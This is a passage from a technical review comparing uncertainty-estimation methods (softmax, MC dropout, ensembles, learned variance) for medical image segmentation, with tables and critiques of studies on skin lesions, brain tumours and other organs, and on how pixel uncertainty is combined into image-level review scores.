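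Some of the apparent misses were due to errors in the reference masks. When the second network gave a high rating to a mask with a low Jaccard index, the cause was usually a corrupted label or a careless expert outline. The AUROCs may therefore understate how well the maps detect poor segmentations.

### Finding the wrong pixels

Jungo and Reyes tested the pixel scores without a second network to interpret them. They trained one U-Net with a little dropout and another with much more around its centre, and scored each with an ordinary softmax pass and with MC dropout. They also tested an ensemble of ten networks, learned variance and two auxiliary networks.

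Two auxiliary networks learned to predict where a segmentation network makes mistakes. One used the segmentation network's last feature maps as input, and the other used the image and the finished mask. Neither changes the mask, so a hospital could add one to a segmentation network it already trusts.

On ISIC 2017 the results were:

| Method | Uncertainty-error overlap | ECE | Images where deleting uncertain lesion pixels helps | Dice |
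|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, light dropout | 0.424 | 7.26% | 26% | 0.814 |
| Softmax, heavy dropout | 0.411 | 9.42% | 27% | 0.780 |
| MC dropout, light | 0.428 | 7.36% | 24% | 0.813 |
| MC dropout, heavy | 0.428 | 8.77% | 17% | 0.794 |
| Ensemble | 0.431 | 7.13% | 31% | 0.831 |
| Auxiliary network, features | 0.421 | 7.22% | 33% | 0.814 |
| Auxiliary network, image and mask | 0.433 | 7.21% | 27% | 0.814 |
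| Learned variance | 0.058 | 7.84% | 12% | 0.820 |

Seven of the eight overlaps lie between 0.411 and 0.433, close to the 0.44 in the earlier worked example, where the flags covered half of the errors and three fifths of the flags were false alarms. Jungo and Reyes left out the standard deviations, so we can't tell from the table whether a gap such as 0.424 to 0.428 is more than noise. They concluded that no method stood out, although the ensemble had the best ranks overall.

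MC dropout helped more when the network had more dropout. With light dropout, sampling raised the overlap by 0.004, while the ECE and the Dice became very slightly worse. With heavy dropout, it raised the overlap from 0.411 to 0.428 and the Dice from 0.780 to 0.794, but the masks were still worse than those from one pass of the lightly regularised network, so sampling only partly made up for the harm done by heavy dropout. Jungo and Reyes recommend using MC dropout at levels where its benefit over softmax is minimal, which leaves little reason to run the extra passes.

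They repeated the comparison on brain tumours from BraTS:

| Method | Uncertainty-error overlap | ECE | Patients where deleting uncertain tumour voxels helps | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, light dropout | 0.432 | 0.93% | 39% | 0.874 |
| Softmax, heavy dropout | 0.409 | 1.76% | 50% | 0.866 |
| MC dropout, light | 0.433 | 0.90% | 36% | 0.874 |
| MC dropout, heavy | 0.433 | 1.23% | 27% | 0.868 |
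| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.92% | 32% | 0.879 |
| Auxiliary network, features | 0.427 | 0.92% | 48% | 0.874 |
| Auxiliary network, image and mask | 0.412 | 0.93% | 48% | 0.874 |
| Learned variance | 0.054 | 1.13% | 6% | 0.872 |

The pattern on BraTS is almost the same as on skin, including the very low overlap for learned variance, but the two auxiliary networks ranked in the opposite order. The one that used the image and mask had the highest overlap on ISIC and nearly the lowest on BraTS, so a hospital would have to test both designs on its own images. Both datasets contain fairly large structures, and Jungo and Reyes caution that very small ones may give different results.

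### From flags to corrections

The fourth column of these tables shows how often software could improve a mask by deleting every lesion pixel it considers uncertain. Let T be the number of correctly labelled lesion pixels, F the false positives and M the missed lesion pixels, so the Jaccard is T / (T + F + M). Suppose the software deletes t correct pixels and f false positives. The t correct pixels become missed pixels and stay in the denominator, so the new Jaccard is

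(T − t) / (T + F + M − f).

Deleting flagged pixels raises a mask's Jaccard index when f/t, the number of false positives deleted per correct pixel deleted, is greater than (T + F + M)/T, where T, F and M are the original counts of correct, false positive and missed pixels. This threshold is 1 divided by the original Jaccard. A mask with a Dice of 0.814 has a Jaccard of 0.69, so the software must delete at least 1.46 false positives for every correct pixel it deletes. On ISIC, no method met this condition on more than a third of images, even with the best threshold for that method. Automatic deletion would therefore fail to improve most masks, so a person has to check the flags.

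A fixed warning threshold is also hard to interpret because calibration varies between images. The networks looked well calibrated on the ISIC test set as a whole, but they were underconfident on about 46% of images and overconfident on 18%. For BraTS, the figures were 28% and 32%. Of the pixels with a confidence of 0.8, 90% may be correct in one image and 70% in another. Switching methods would help little, since the methods had similar calibration errors on the individual cases that Jungo and Reyes plotted.

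### Whether learned variance had a fair test

Both studies used the variance output alone as the uncertainty map, so the map leaves out how close the logits are to the decision boundary. In DeVries and Taylor's experiment, the second network couldn't recover this information because it received the finished mask without the probabilities used to make it.

On ISIC, the network with learned variance had a Dice of 0.820, higher than every method except the ensemble. Its logits were therefore good enough to segment lesions, but Jungo and Reyes did not use them to score errors. A fairer test would average the class probabilities over the noise and any dropout passes, then take the entropy of the average. The result might well be close to the other methods' 0.42 or 0.43, but neither study measured it.

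DeVries and Taylor attribute the poor result to aleatoric uncertainty mainly reflecting noise in the data, which makes it a bad guide to the model's failures. Another possible explanation is that the training loss doesn't reward a large predicted variance at pixels where the logit difference is near zero, and many errors lie at such pixels. The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations. They are good evidence against using learned variance alone, but provide little evidence about the joint approach.

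The ECE barely reflected the problem. It was 7.8% for learned variance and 7.3% for softmax, although the overlap for learned variance was less than a seventh of that for softmax. To compute the ECE for learned variance, Jungo and Reyes scaled the uncertainty to a number q between 0 and 1 and set the confidence in the predicted label to 1 − q/2.

*SkiNet* (Singh, Gorantla and colleagues, 2020) uses a score that combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for ISIC 2018 images. It avoids learned variance, which requires changes to the network and its loss. Instead, each pass uses a differently altered copy of the image and a new dropout mask, and the entropy of the average probability measures the total uncertainty. If the segmentation is certain enough, a second network diagnoses the lesion from the segmented image. Otherwise, it uses the original image. Zepf and colleagues also combined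 aleatoric and epistemic models on ISIC, but they tested how well this detects unfamiliar images, not segmentation errors.

### Uncertainty and disagreement between experts

In *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021) compared a plain softmax U-Net with an ensemble of four U-Nets, MC dropout and a probabilistic U-Net, which adds a random input so that it can produce several plausible masks for one image. They trained all four methods with cross-entropy on 1,500 ISIC 2018 images and measured the entropy at each pixel, averaging 16 samples for the methods that produce more than one prediction.

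Uncertainty was higher at wrong pixels than at correct ones for every method. The link between uncertainty and error was weakest for MC dropout on skin lesions, because its uncertainty stayed high at many correct pixels. Czolbe and colleagues chose the dropout rate, 0.5, by how closely the range of sampled masks matched the reference masks. A rate that produces varied masks may be too high for finding errors, which would fit Jungo and Reyes's results with heavy dropout. The comparison uses correlations and median uncertainties, so it can't rank the other methods precisely, but Czolbe and colleagues judged the simple U-Net competitive for this task.

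They also used CT scans of lung nodules, each marked by four radiologists. Because the ISIC images had only one outline each, the nodules were the better test of whether uncertainty follows disagreement between experts. For every method, the median entropy was below 0.1 bits where the radiologists agreed and above 0.7 bits where they disagreed. Entropy differed little between pixels with a 3–1 split and those with a 2–2 split. This is partly to be expected, since a network that matched the votes exactly would have an entropy of 0.81 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

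Even the single softmax pass therefore captured much of the ambiguity in the labels. In skin-lesion images, this can look like poor error detection. If the network's uncertainty is high at a faint border but its label matches the single reference, the pixel counts as a false alarm, although another expert might have drawn the border elsewhere.

Czolbe and colleagues found that labelling randomly chosen images reduced the test loss faster than labelling the most uncertain ones on both datasets. They started with 50 labelled images and added 25 at a time, using total entropy to measure uncertainty. In the nodule dataset, the most uncertain images were often those on which the radiologists disagreed, so these images gave the network conflicting labels.

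*Uncertainty-Guided Dual-Domain Learning for Reliable Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty maps with expert disagreement on skin lesions. Three dermatologists outlined 100 ambiguous lesions again. The correlation between the uncertainty map and their disagreement was 0.43 for a U-Net with MC dropout, 0.49 for a newer network with test-time augmentation and 0.53 for the paper's own network.

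Their network makes a first prediction, uses its uncertainty to guide a second, and trains with a loss that penalises errors less at uncertain pixels. The uncertainty map shows the entropy of the resulting probabilities, so it needs no random sampling. Against the dermatologists' consensus, the average Jaccard was 0.74 for their network and 0.63 for the U-Net. Because the networks differed in accuracy, the comparison doesn't show that entropy is a better score than MC dropout.

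Dai and colleagues also measured calibration for 21 networks on the ISIC 2017 test images. Their new network had the highest Jaccard, 0.820, and the lowest ECE, 10.9%. Among the other networks, more accurate masks did not reliably come with better calibration. CDMT-UNet had a higher Jaccard than the ordinary U-Net (0.782 against 0.749) but also a higher ECE (18.7% against 15.8%). The softmax results from 2018 and 2019 therefore may not carry over to newer designs, although ECE doesn't measure how well a score ranks errors.

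### Later predictions of mask quality

Elfatimi and Shah (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantified Deep Learning and Regression Analysis Framework for Image Segmentation*, studied how uncertainty relates to Dice on 2,935 images from ISIC 2019. They compared MC dropout with Bayes by backprop, which learns an average and a spread for each weight and draws new weights for every pass. They measured each pixel's uncertainty as the gap between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the predictions from 50 passes, which captures disagreement between passes but not ambiguity on which they agree.

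The rank correlation between an image's overall uncertainty and its Dice was −0.85 for ordinary moles, −0.56 for melanomas and −0.42 for seborrheic keratoses. The score was least informative for keratoses, the benign growths on which the best entries in the 2018 challenge failed most often. A single uncertainty threshold for all lesions would therefore be least useful for keratoses, even though warnings matter most for them.

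The result for moles needs some caution. The correlation with Dice was −0.02 for uncertainty inside the lesion and 0.13 for uncertainty outside it, so it is hard to see why the two together would correlate so strongly with Dice. Elfatimi and Shah computed these regional values with the expert's mask, which a clinic would not have for a new image.

The location of the uncertainty also varied with the method. With networks trained from scratch, MC dropout put most of the uncertainty inside the lesion in 2,927 images, while Bayes by backprop put most of it on the border in 2,682. The MC dropout masks were better, with a median Dice of 0.881 against 0.816. Both methods labelled a pixel as lesion only if its average output exceeded 0.95, which is unusually strict and turns many fairly confident lesion pixels into background. The maps may look different at the usual threshold of 0.5. The study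 also has no softmax baseline, so it can't show whether the 50 passes used by each method improve on softmax confidence.

Sikha, Riera-Marín and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling*, returned to DeVries and Taylor's design. They used 2,500 images from HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopy images, with half for training and half for testing. The second network predicted Dice from the mask and an uncertainty map. The table shows R², the share of the variation in Dice that the predictions explained:

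| Uncertainty map | MC dropout | Ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum average probability | 93.3% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Entropy | 90.6% | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| Mutual information | 91.1% | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| Average KL divergence from the mean prediction | 92.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |

The two disagreement measures in the last rows did no better than maximum probability, which uses only the averaged prediction. The smaller differences are probably noise. Under Sikha and colleagues' formulas, the last two rows are the same quantity, because the average KL divergence of each pass from the mean equals the mutual information. Yet their results differ by up to 4.8 points, and by 12.7 points for test-time augmentation when the second network also received the image. If the software follows the formulas, these gaps come from training the second network, not from the scores.

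R² is also a poor way to compare the columns, because it depends on how much the masks vary in quality. If the predictions have a typical error of 0.1, R² is 56% when the standard deviation of the Dice scores is 0.15, and 92% when it is 0.35. A method that produces more very bad masks can therefore have a higher R² without predicting Dice more accurately.

In a separate comparison by RMSE, MC dropout came last instead of first, with 0.209 against 0.132 for the ensemble and 0.153 for test-time augmentation. The MC dropout figure can't come from the same predictions as its R² of 93.3%, because Dice scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which would limit the RMSE to 0.13 at that R². Sikha and colleagues set these values beside older ones that match DeVries and Taylor's, but the older values are errors in predicting Jaccard on different images. They did not test single-pass softmax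 on their own data, so the apparent improvement from 0.168 for softmax to 0.132 for the ensemble does not compare the two methods under the same conditions.

In lesion classification, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) reached 90% accuracy with MC dropout by referring 35% of cases to physicians (*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*); Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) found that five uncertainty methods largely agreed on which images were difficult (*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*).

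## Whether the result holds for brain tumours and other organs

On skin lesions, an ordinary softmax score detected wrong pixels about as well as Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. Jungo and colleagues ran the fullest check of that result outside dermatology. They compared twelve variants on brain tumours, using 100 BraTS patients for training and 160 for testing. An earlier study by Jungo and Reyes treated the tumour as one region, but the later study also scored the tumour core and the enhancing tumour, which are smaller and harder to segment.

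The regions are nested, so the network produced a separate probability for each, equivalent to a two-class softmax over "inside" and "outside". The baseline score is the entropy of that probability after one forward pass.

### Twelve variants on brain tumours

Eight of the variants come from four networks that differ only in their dropout. One had a light rate of 0.05 after every convolution, another had a rate of 0.5 at every pooling and upsampling step, a third had 0.5 at the two deepest steps only, and the last learned its rates through concrete dropout. Jungo and colleagues scored each network once with a single pass and once with MC dropout. They added an ensemble of ten networks, learned variance, and two auxiliary networks trained to predict errors. The table gives the uncertainty-error overlap:

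| Method | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dropout, one pass | 0.427 | 0.410 | 0.401 |
| Light dropout, MC | 0.433 | 0.410 | 0.403 |
| Heavy dropout at every step, one pass | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.395 |
| Heavy dropout at every step, MC | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.400 |
| Heavy dropout at the deepest steps, one pass | 0.434 | 0.409 | 0.403 |
| Heavy dropout at the deepest steps, MC | 0.435 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
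| Concrete dropout, one pass | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.407 |
| Concrete dropout, MC | 0.431 | 0.422 | 0.409 |
| Ensemble | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| Auxiliary network, image and mask | 0.428 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
| Auxiliary network, features | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.423 |
| Learned variance | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

MC dropout gave a higher overlap than a single pass in ten of the twelve comparisons. The gain is probably real but tiny, at 0.003 on average and 0.007 at most. When a method flags as many voxels as there are errors, the overlap equals the share of errors it catches. In a scan with 10,000 wrong voxels, an increase from 0.427 to 0.433 would then mean catching 60 more of them.

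How dropout was used during training mattered about as much as sampling at test time. On the whole tumour, a single pass through the network with dropout at its deepest steps had an overlap of 0.434, slightly above MC dropout with the light rate. The ensemble was best on the whole tumour but worse than a plain single pass on the tumour core.

MC dropout improved the masks more when the dropout was heavy. In the network with a rate of 0.5 at every step, it raised the whole-tumour Dice from 0.817 to 0.874 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 1.6% to 1.0%. But a single pass with light dropout already had a Dice of 0.869, so most of the gain in Dice only recovered what the high rate had lost. On the enhancing tumour, sampling worsened the same network's ECE from 0.38% to 0.46%. Jungo and colleagues recommend an ensemble where resources allow and otherwise MC dropout, with the dropout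 chosen mainly to benefit training.

Learned variance did even worse on brain tumours than on skin. Its ECE on the whole tumour was 12.2%, against 1.1% for the baseline. A network with a Dice of 0.874 cannot have mislabelled close to 12% of the brain, so most of the gap must come from correctly labelled voxels with high variance. As in the skin studies, the variance was used alone.

### Calibration by patient

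For the whole tumour, good calibration over the BraTS test set hid opposite errors in individual patients. Jungo and colleagues found the same pattern in the two smaller regions:

| Region | Underconfident | Overconfident | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Tumour core | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| Enhancing tumour | 21% | 41% | 38% |

They attribute this partly to the dependence between neighbouring voxels. Neighbours look alike and share most of their features inside the network, so within one patient the network's confidence in them tends to be wrong in the same direction.

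Predictions were overconfident for more patients in the enhancing tumour than in any other region, but its average ECE was the lowest, at 0.31% for the baseline compared with 1.06% for the whole tumour. Easy background lowers ECE most when the region is small, so ranking the regions by ECE would have made the one with the most overconfidence look the best calibrated. As with the skin images, all the methods except learned variance had similar calibration. Jungo and colleagues had more success when they combined the voxel scores into one warning per patient.

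### Two networks with the same AUROC

Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, applied MC dropout to 126 patients from BraTS 2021, using two networks and 20 passes. The first network, SegResNet, was already trained, and they switched dropout on only at test time. They trained the second, a U-Net with residual connections, with dropout from the start.

| | SegResNet | U-Net |
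|---|---|---|
| AUROC, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| AUROC, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Average entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| ECE, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| ECE, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |

The networks have nearly identical AUROCs. But the U-Net's entropy on the enhancing tumour stayed close to zero even in patients whose Dice score was below 0.6. Doctors use this region to judge whether treatment is working, and the uncertainty map would not have shown them these errors. Wong and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

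The AUROC is harder to compare directly with entropy, Dice and ECE because it is a single figure for each network, while they have a value for each region. The enhancing tumour is small, so poor ranking there could leave the overall AUROC almost unchanged. A separate AUROC for that region might have shown the failure.

The ECE of 0.915 is also too high to fit the other results. Wong and colleagues calculated it over voxels that were enhancing tumour in the reference or had a predicted probability above 0.1. If the gap between a bin's average probability and its true share of tumour is more than 0.5, the fraction of mislabelled voxels in that bin is at least as large as the gap. For example, if the probability is 0.95 and only 3% of the voxels are tumour, 97% are mislabelled. For the gaps to average 0.915, at least 83% of the scored voxels would have to be mislabelled, and the Dice over them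 could be at most 0.29, but the average Dice was 0.714. The near-zero entropy in badly segmented patients is better evidence of overconfidence than this ECE.

SegResNet's results may also be inflated, possibly because the network trained on some of the test cases. Later editions of BraTS reuse many patients from earlier ones. The network's Dice for enhancing tumour is 0.918 here, far above the 0.79 published for the 2018 edition.

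Wong and colleagues used only Dice to compare an ordinary forward pass with MC dropout. They did not calculate the AUROC of the ordinary softmax score, so we cannot attribute the AUROC of 0.97 to sampling.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Suppose a scan has a million voxels and the network mislabels 1% of them. A threshold that catches 90% of the errors and flags only 5% of the correct voxels corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, if the scores of wrong and correct voxels follow bell curves of equal width.

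| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the 58,500 flagged voxels are wrong, because correct voxels are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would raise that share, but with the same bell curves, raising it to half would mean missing about a third of all errors.

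Counting voxels somewhat overstates the reviewer's work, because many falsely flagged voxels lie beside real errors along the tumour's edge and the reviewer can check them together.

### Dropout variance on 2D brain images

Rare errors can also make a score look worse than it is. In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with gliomas, meningiomas or pituitary tumours. Saumya B trained a U-Net four times, once without augmentation and once each with flipped, rotated and rescaled images, then made 50 dropout passes over each test image and correlated the variance at each pixel with whether the predicted label was wrong.

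The Pearson correlation was between 0.30 and 0.38, and the rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.12. Saumya B concludes that the variance is of only limited help in finding errors.

A rank correlation of 0.11 would be very weak between two continuous quantities. Here one of them is a yes-or-no label that is almost always "no". If e is the share of wrong pixels and no two pixels have the same score, then

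rank correlation = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(3e(1 − e)).

Tumour filled 1.66% of the pixels, and the network without augmentation had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.78. That implies an error rate of about 0.6%, so even an uncertainty score that ranked every wrong pixel above every correct one could reach a correlation of only 0.13. The observed 0.11 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.92. This conversion is approximate, because the study averaged the correlations over images with different error rates. But the same result could be described as weak correlation or strong error detection, depending on the measure.

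The result at the tumour's outline is clearly negative, with both correlations between −0.01 and 0.05 among pixels on the predicted boundary. Errors are common there, so a low maximum possible correlation can't explain the result. Saumya B suggests that predictive entropy or mutual information might do better, but did not test them. Entropy may also be a poor guide to errors there, because the outline is where the probability crosses 0.5. A well-calibrated network is wrong about half the time at such pixels, and no score based on that probability can identify which ones are wrong.

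The study has no single-pass score, so it can't show whether the problem comes from dropout, variance or the outline itself. Saumya B also split the data by image rather than by patient, so slices of the same tumour may appear in both the training and test sets.

### Prostate, spine, breast and whole-body scans

In online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer, staff rescan the patient before each session and adjust the plan while the patient lies on the table, so quick warnings about bad contours would be especially useful. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) tested MC dropout on 65 MRI scans from ten patients. Their 2D U-Net segmented the prostate, bladder and rectum, with 50 passes per image.

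For each structure, the uncertainty was −p̄ ln p̄, where p̄ is the average probability of that structure. A threshold of 0.10 would flag at least 70% of the wrong pixels and at most 3% of the correct ones, because at least 97% of the correct ones scored 0.05 or less. If 1% of a million pixels were wrong, it would flag at least 7,000 wrong pixels and up to 29,700 correct ones. It could miss up to 30% of the errors. These would be confident mistakes even after 50 passes, with an average probability below about 0.03 or above about 0.89.

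Van Lente and colleagues put more weight on another test, in which they divided the pixels into "certain" and "uncertain" groups at thresholds from 0.30 to 0.36. Dice was much lower in the uncertain group and fell further as the threshold rose. Much of that fall follows from the formula for the uncertainty score, which leaves out the matching term for 1 − p̄ and therefore peaks at a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.5. A score above 0.35 requires a probability between about 0.26 and 0.49. The network gives most such pixels another label, so the uncertain group contains few correctly predicted pixels of the structure and its Dice has to be low. A doubtful false positive with a probability of 0.63 scores only 0.29 and counts as certain at every threshold they tried. They did not test a single-pass score.

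Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, studied MRI scans in which infected bone fades into the swelling around it. They trained five networks on different parts of the data from one hospital and tested them on 50 patients from two other hospitals. Each prediction averaged 150 dropout passes, 30 from each network. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error rate was 0.74. When they sorted the patients into three groups by average uncertainty, the error rates were 2.1%, 8.7% and 18.4%, from the least to the most uncertain group.

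This grouping shows which patients have more errors, but not which pixels are wrong. The study's AUC of 0.912 doesn't show that either, because it measures how well the network separates lesion from background. The reported ECE of 0.092 compares normalised entropy with the error rate, and the two should not match even in a perfectly calibrated network. In such a network, pixels with a lesion probability of 0.9 are misclassified 10% of the time but have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

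Duan and colleagues also set a threshold for sending whole cases to a doctor, which caught 84.3% of the patients with a Dice below 0.80. No whole number of patients out of 50 or fewer gives that percentage, but its confidence interval, 62% to 95%, is exactly what 16 out of 19 would give.

Nine doctors then reviewed 30 cases, half of them with an uncertainty map. With the map, their average trust in the segmentation rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Duan and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of good, middling and poor masks, so higher trust is not an improvement in itself. They did not measure whether the doctors corrected more errors. In four of the five worst failures, the map did highlight the wrongly segmented region. The study has no single-pass score and mixes the networks and dropout passes together, so it can't show what either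 kind of sampling contributed.

Breast ultrasound provides a simple check on calibration figures. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports these results:

| Method | Wrong pixels | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 4.05% | 3.67% |
| Ensemble of five | 3.93% | 3.00% |
| Both combined | 3.96% | 3.03% |

A network that assigned 100% confidence everywhere would have an ECE equal to its error rate. MC dropout's ECE is only 0.4 percentage points below its error rate, so its confidence was close to useless as a probability, even though an ECE under 4% seems low. The ensemble did better, and adding dropout to it gave no further improvement. The comparison doesn't include ordinary softmax.

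In whole-body PET/CT scans, the network can miss entire lesions, a problem that is less visible with a single tumour. PET shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, and CT shows the anatomy. Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, trained five nnU-Nets and measured their disagreement with mutual information; they did not use MC dropout. Uncertainty was higher at wrong voxels than at correct ones, and it separated false positives better than missed lesions.

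A likely reason is that a false positive often needs only some of the networks to mark a lesion, whereas the networks don't disagree about a lesion that all five miss. The test also excluded correctly labelled background, which keeps millions of easy voxels from inflating the AUROC. This suits false positives, because a reviewer has to distinguish them from real lesions in the mask. It suits missed lesions less well, because a reviewer has to find them among correct background voxels, but the test compared them with correctly detected lesions.

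In their example images, Biswas and colleagues noticed that each of the five networks was confident in its own answer even where they disagreed. Supporters of ensembles predict this kind of error, which a single network's softmax score would probably miss. But they compared single networks with the ensemble only on mask quality, so they didn't measure how often this happens.

They also gave the uncertainty map to a new set of networks as a third input, alongside the PET and CT images. On 321 test scans, this cut the missed lesion volume by about a third but more than doubled the false-positive volume, and average Dice barely changed (from 62.0% to 61.7%). The areas where the first networks disagreed contained missed lesions but also a good deal of healthy tissue.

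### Ranking against calibration

Wong and colleagues want the confidence values themselves to be accurate, as well as the ranking of errors. But Maganti (2026) argues in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* that calibration is the wrong target when the aim is to pass doubtful pixels to a person. In the paper's experiments, a U-Net traced blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Temperature scaling made the expected calibration error slightly worse and, as expected, left the ranking of errors unchanged.

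On the 20 main test images, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.881 with test-time augmentation, 0.833 with an ensemble of five and 0.722 with 30 passes of MC dropout. Another of Maganti's tables lists 0.838 for 30 dropout passes, which would make MC dropout about as good as the ensemble. The AUROC for a single pass is exactly 0.500, as it would be if every pixel had the same score. Maganti apparently did not use softmax entropy to score errors, so this result is not evidence against softmax entropy.

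One result suggests that the softmax score would have done well. Maganti multiplied the mutual information from MC dropout by 1 − 2|p̄ − 0.5|, the margin score from earlier, calculated from the average probability. With mutual information alone, the chosen threshold flagged 33% of the pixels, and about 10% of those were errors, hardly more than the 6.6% expected by chance. With the extra factor, it flagged 11%, and about a third of those were errors. Closeness to 0.5 therefore added a lot of information that disagreement between passes did not provide. Maganti did not test that factor alone.

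Whether it is enough for uncertainty to rank wrong pixels above correct ones depends on how a hospital uses the scores. Suppose the wrong pixels in patient A have an uncertainty of 0.6 and the correct ones 0.2, while in patient B the values are 0.1 and 0.01. The AUROC is a perfect 1 for each patient, but a threshold of 0.3 catches every error in A and none in B, and a threshold of 0.05 flags every pixel in A. Averaging the two patients' AUROCs would still give 1, while pooling their pixels would give 0.75 if both patients have the same number of wrong pixels and the same number of correct ones.

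Reviewing the most uncertain 5% of pixels in every image solves the problem of patients A and B, because it depends only on how the pixels rank within each image. Maganti's argument works best for this use. However, the right percentage to review remains an open question. Even with a perfect ranking, if 1% of the pixels are wrong, four fifths of the reviewed pixels are correct and didn't need checking, and if 20% are wrong, three quarters of the errors go unreviewed.

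If confidence is calibrated, adding up one minus the confidence over all pixels gives the expected number of errors. To give this number for each patient, confidence would have to be calibrated for each patient, and Jungo and colleagues found that this was true for fewer than 40% of brain-tumour patients. A single temperature can't fix this, because lowering confidence enough for patients on whom the model is overconfident worsens calibration for those on whom it is underconfident.

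Both sides accept that confident errors are the most dangerous. Maganti's example is a thin vessel that the network labels as background with near certainty. When pixels are ranked by uncertainty, those in the vessel are near the bottom, and temperature scaling does not move them up.

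## From uncertain pixels to images sent for human review

Choosing which scans a person should review requires one score per image. Sending individual pixels for review, as Maganti did with retinal vessels, may save less time than it seems to. *Better than Average* (2026) points out that a specialist still has to look at the image.

Aggregation combines many pixel scores into one image score. Zenk and colleagues argue that it is crucial for finding failed masks and that few studies have examined it closely. In their tests, changing the aggregation method often made more difference than changing the source of the uncertainty.

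### Why the average misleads

The simplest image score is the average uncertainty over all pixels. Suppose two images of the same size each show one round lesion, with a radius of 20 pixels in one and 60 in the other. The network segments both correctly and is uncertain only in a border 2 pixels wide. The border's area is 2πr × 2, or about 251 pixels for the small lesion and 754 for the large one. The image with the large lesion therefore scores three times as high, although neither mask needs review. In a 3D scan the border is a surface, so tripling the radius would give nine times as many uncertain voxels.

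This difference can hide a segmentation failure. If the network misses 450 of the small lesion's 1,257 pixels and all 450 are uncertain, the Dice score falls to 0.78. The image then has about 700 uncertain pixels, still fewer than the image with the correctly segmented large lesion.

The bias is also in the opposite direction to that of Dice, which penalizes the same error more in a small lesion. If both outlines are one pixel too tight, 1 − Dice is 0.051 for the small lesion, three times the 0.017 for the large one. The average uncertainty is instead three times as high for the large lesion.

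### Other ways to combine the scores

One remedy is to leave the border out of the score. Jungo and colleagues masked a band three voxels wide along the predicted outline, and Zenk and colleagues used a width of four. In the example, this removes all the uncertainty, so both lesions correctly score zero. But it also removes the warning about real errors near the outline, and it may leave almost no pixels to score in a thin structure. A milder version keeps every pixel and gives more weight to uncertainty far from the outline.

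Dividing the total uncertainty by the size of the lesion reverses the bias. The example lesions have 0.20 and 0.067 uncertain pixels per lesion pixel, so the small one now looks three times as uncertain. This matches how much a one-pixel error lowers Dice, so the correction is sensible if Dice defines failure. It is less suitable if a clinic cares about the absolute error in tumour volume.

Another option is to score an image by its most uncertain patch. The software slides a small window, for instance 10 × 10 pixels, over the map, averages the uncertainty at each position and keeps the highest average. A window across the border contains about 20 uncertain pixels out of 100 for either lesion, whereas a doubtful area inside the lesion could fill the window. However, an image with one doubtful area gets the same score as an image with ten.

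A regression model can learn the combination instead. The software calculates features of the uncertainty map, such as its average inside and outside the lesion, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) uses them to predict the Dice score. DeVries and Taylor's second network made a similar prediction from the whole map. Both need training images with reference masks, including some that the segmentation network did badly on.

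Pairwise Dice, which Roy and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares whole masks:

1. Produce M masks of the same image with MC dropout or an ensemble.
2. Calculate the Dice between every pair of masks, which gives M(M − 1)/2 values.
3. Average these values and use the result as the confidence in the image.

Five masks form ten pairs. If four of the masks overlap each other with a Dice of 0.95 and the fifth overlaps none of them, six pairs have a Dice of 0.95 and four have 0, so the confidence, which is the mean, is 0.57. A correct mask with a slightly uncertain border keeps a high score whatever its size, although small lesions lose more from a shifted border, as they do when the software compares a mask with the reference. The score needs no training and no reference mask, but a single softmax pass can't provide it because it gives only one mask. The confidence also stays high if all the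 masks contain the same error.

### Brain tumours: the average against learned features

Jungo and colleagues compared three kinds of aggregation on their 160 BraTS test patients, using the same twelve variants they had tested on single voxels. They counted a mask as failed if its Dice score was below the average agreement between human raters for that tumour region in the 2013 BraTS challenge.

With the plain average, the AUROC for finding failed masks was close to 0.5, no better than guessing. For the enhancing tumour it was below 0.5, so masks with more uncertainty tended to be better. The size bias would produce this result if large tumours have both longer borders and higher Dice scores.

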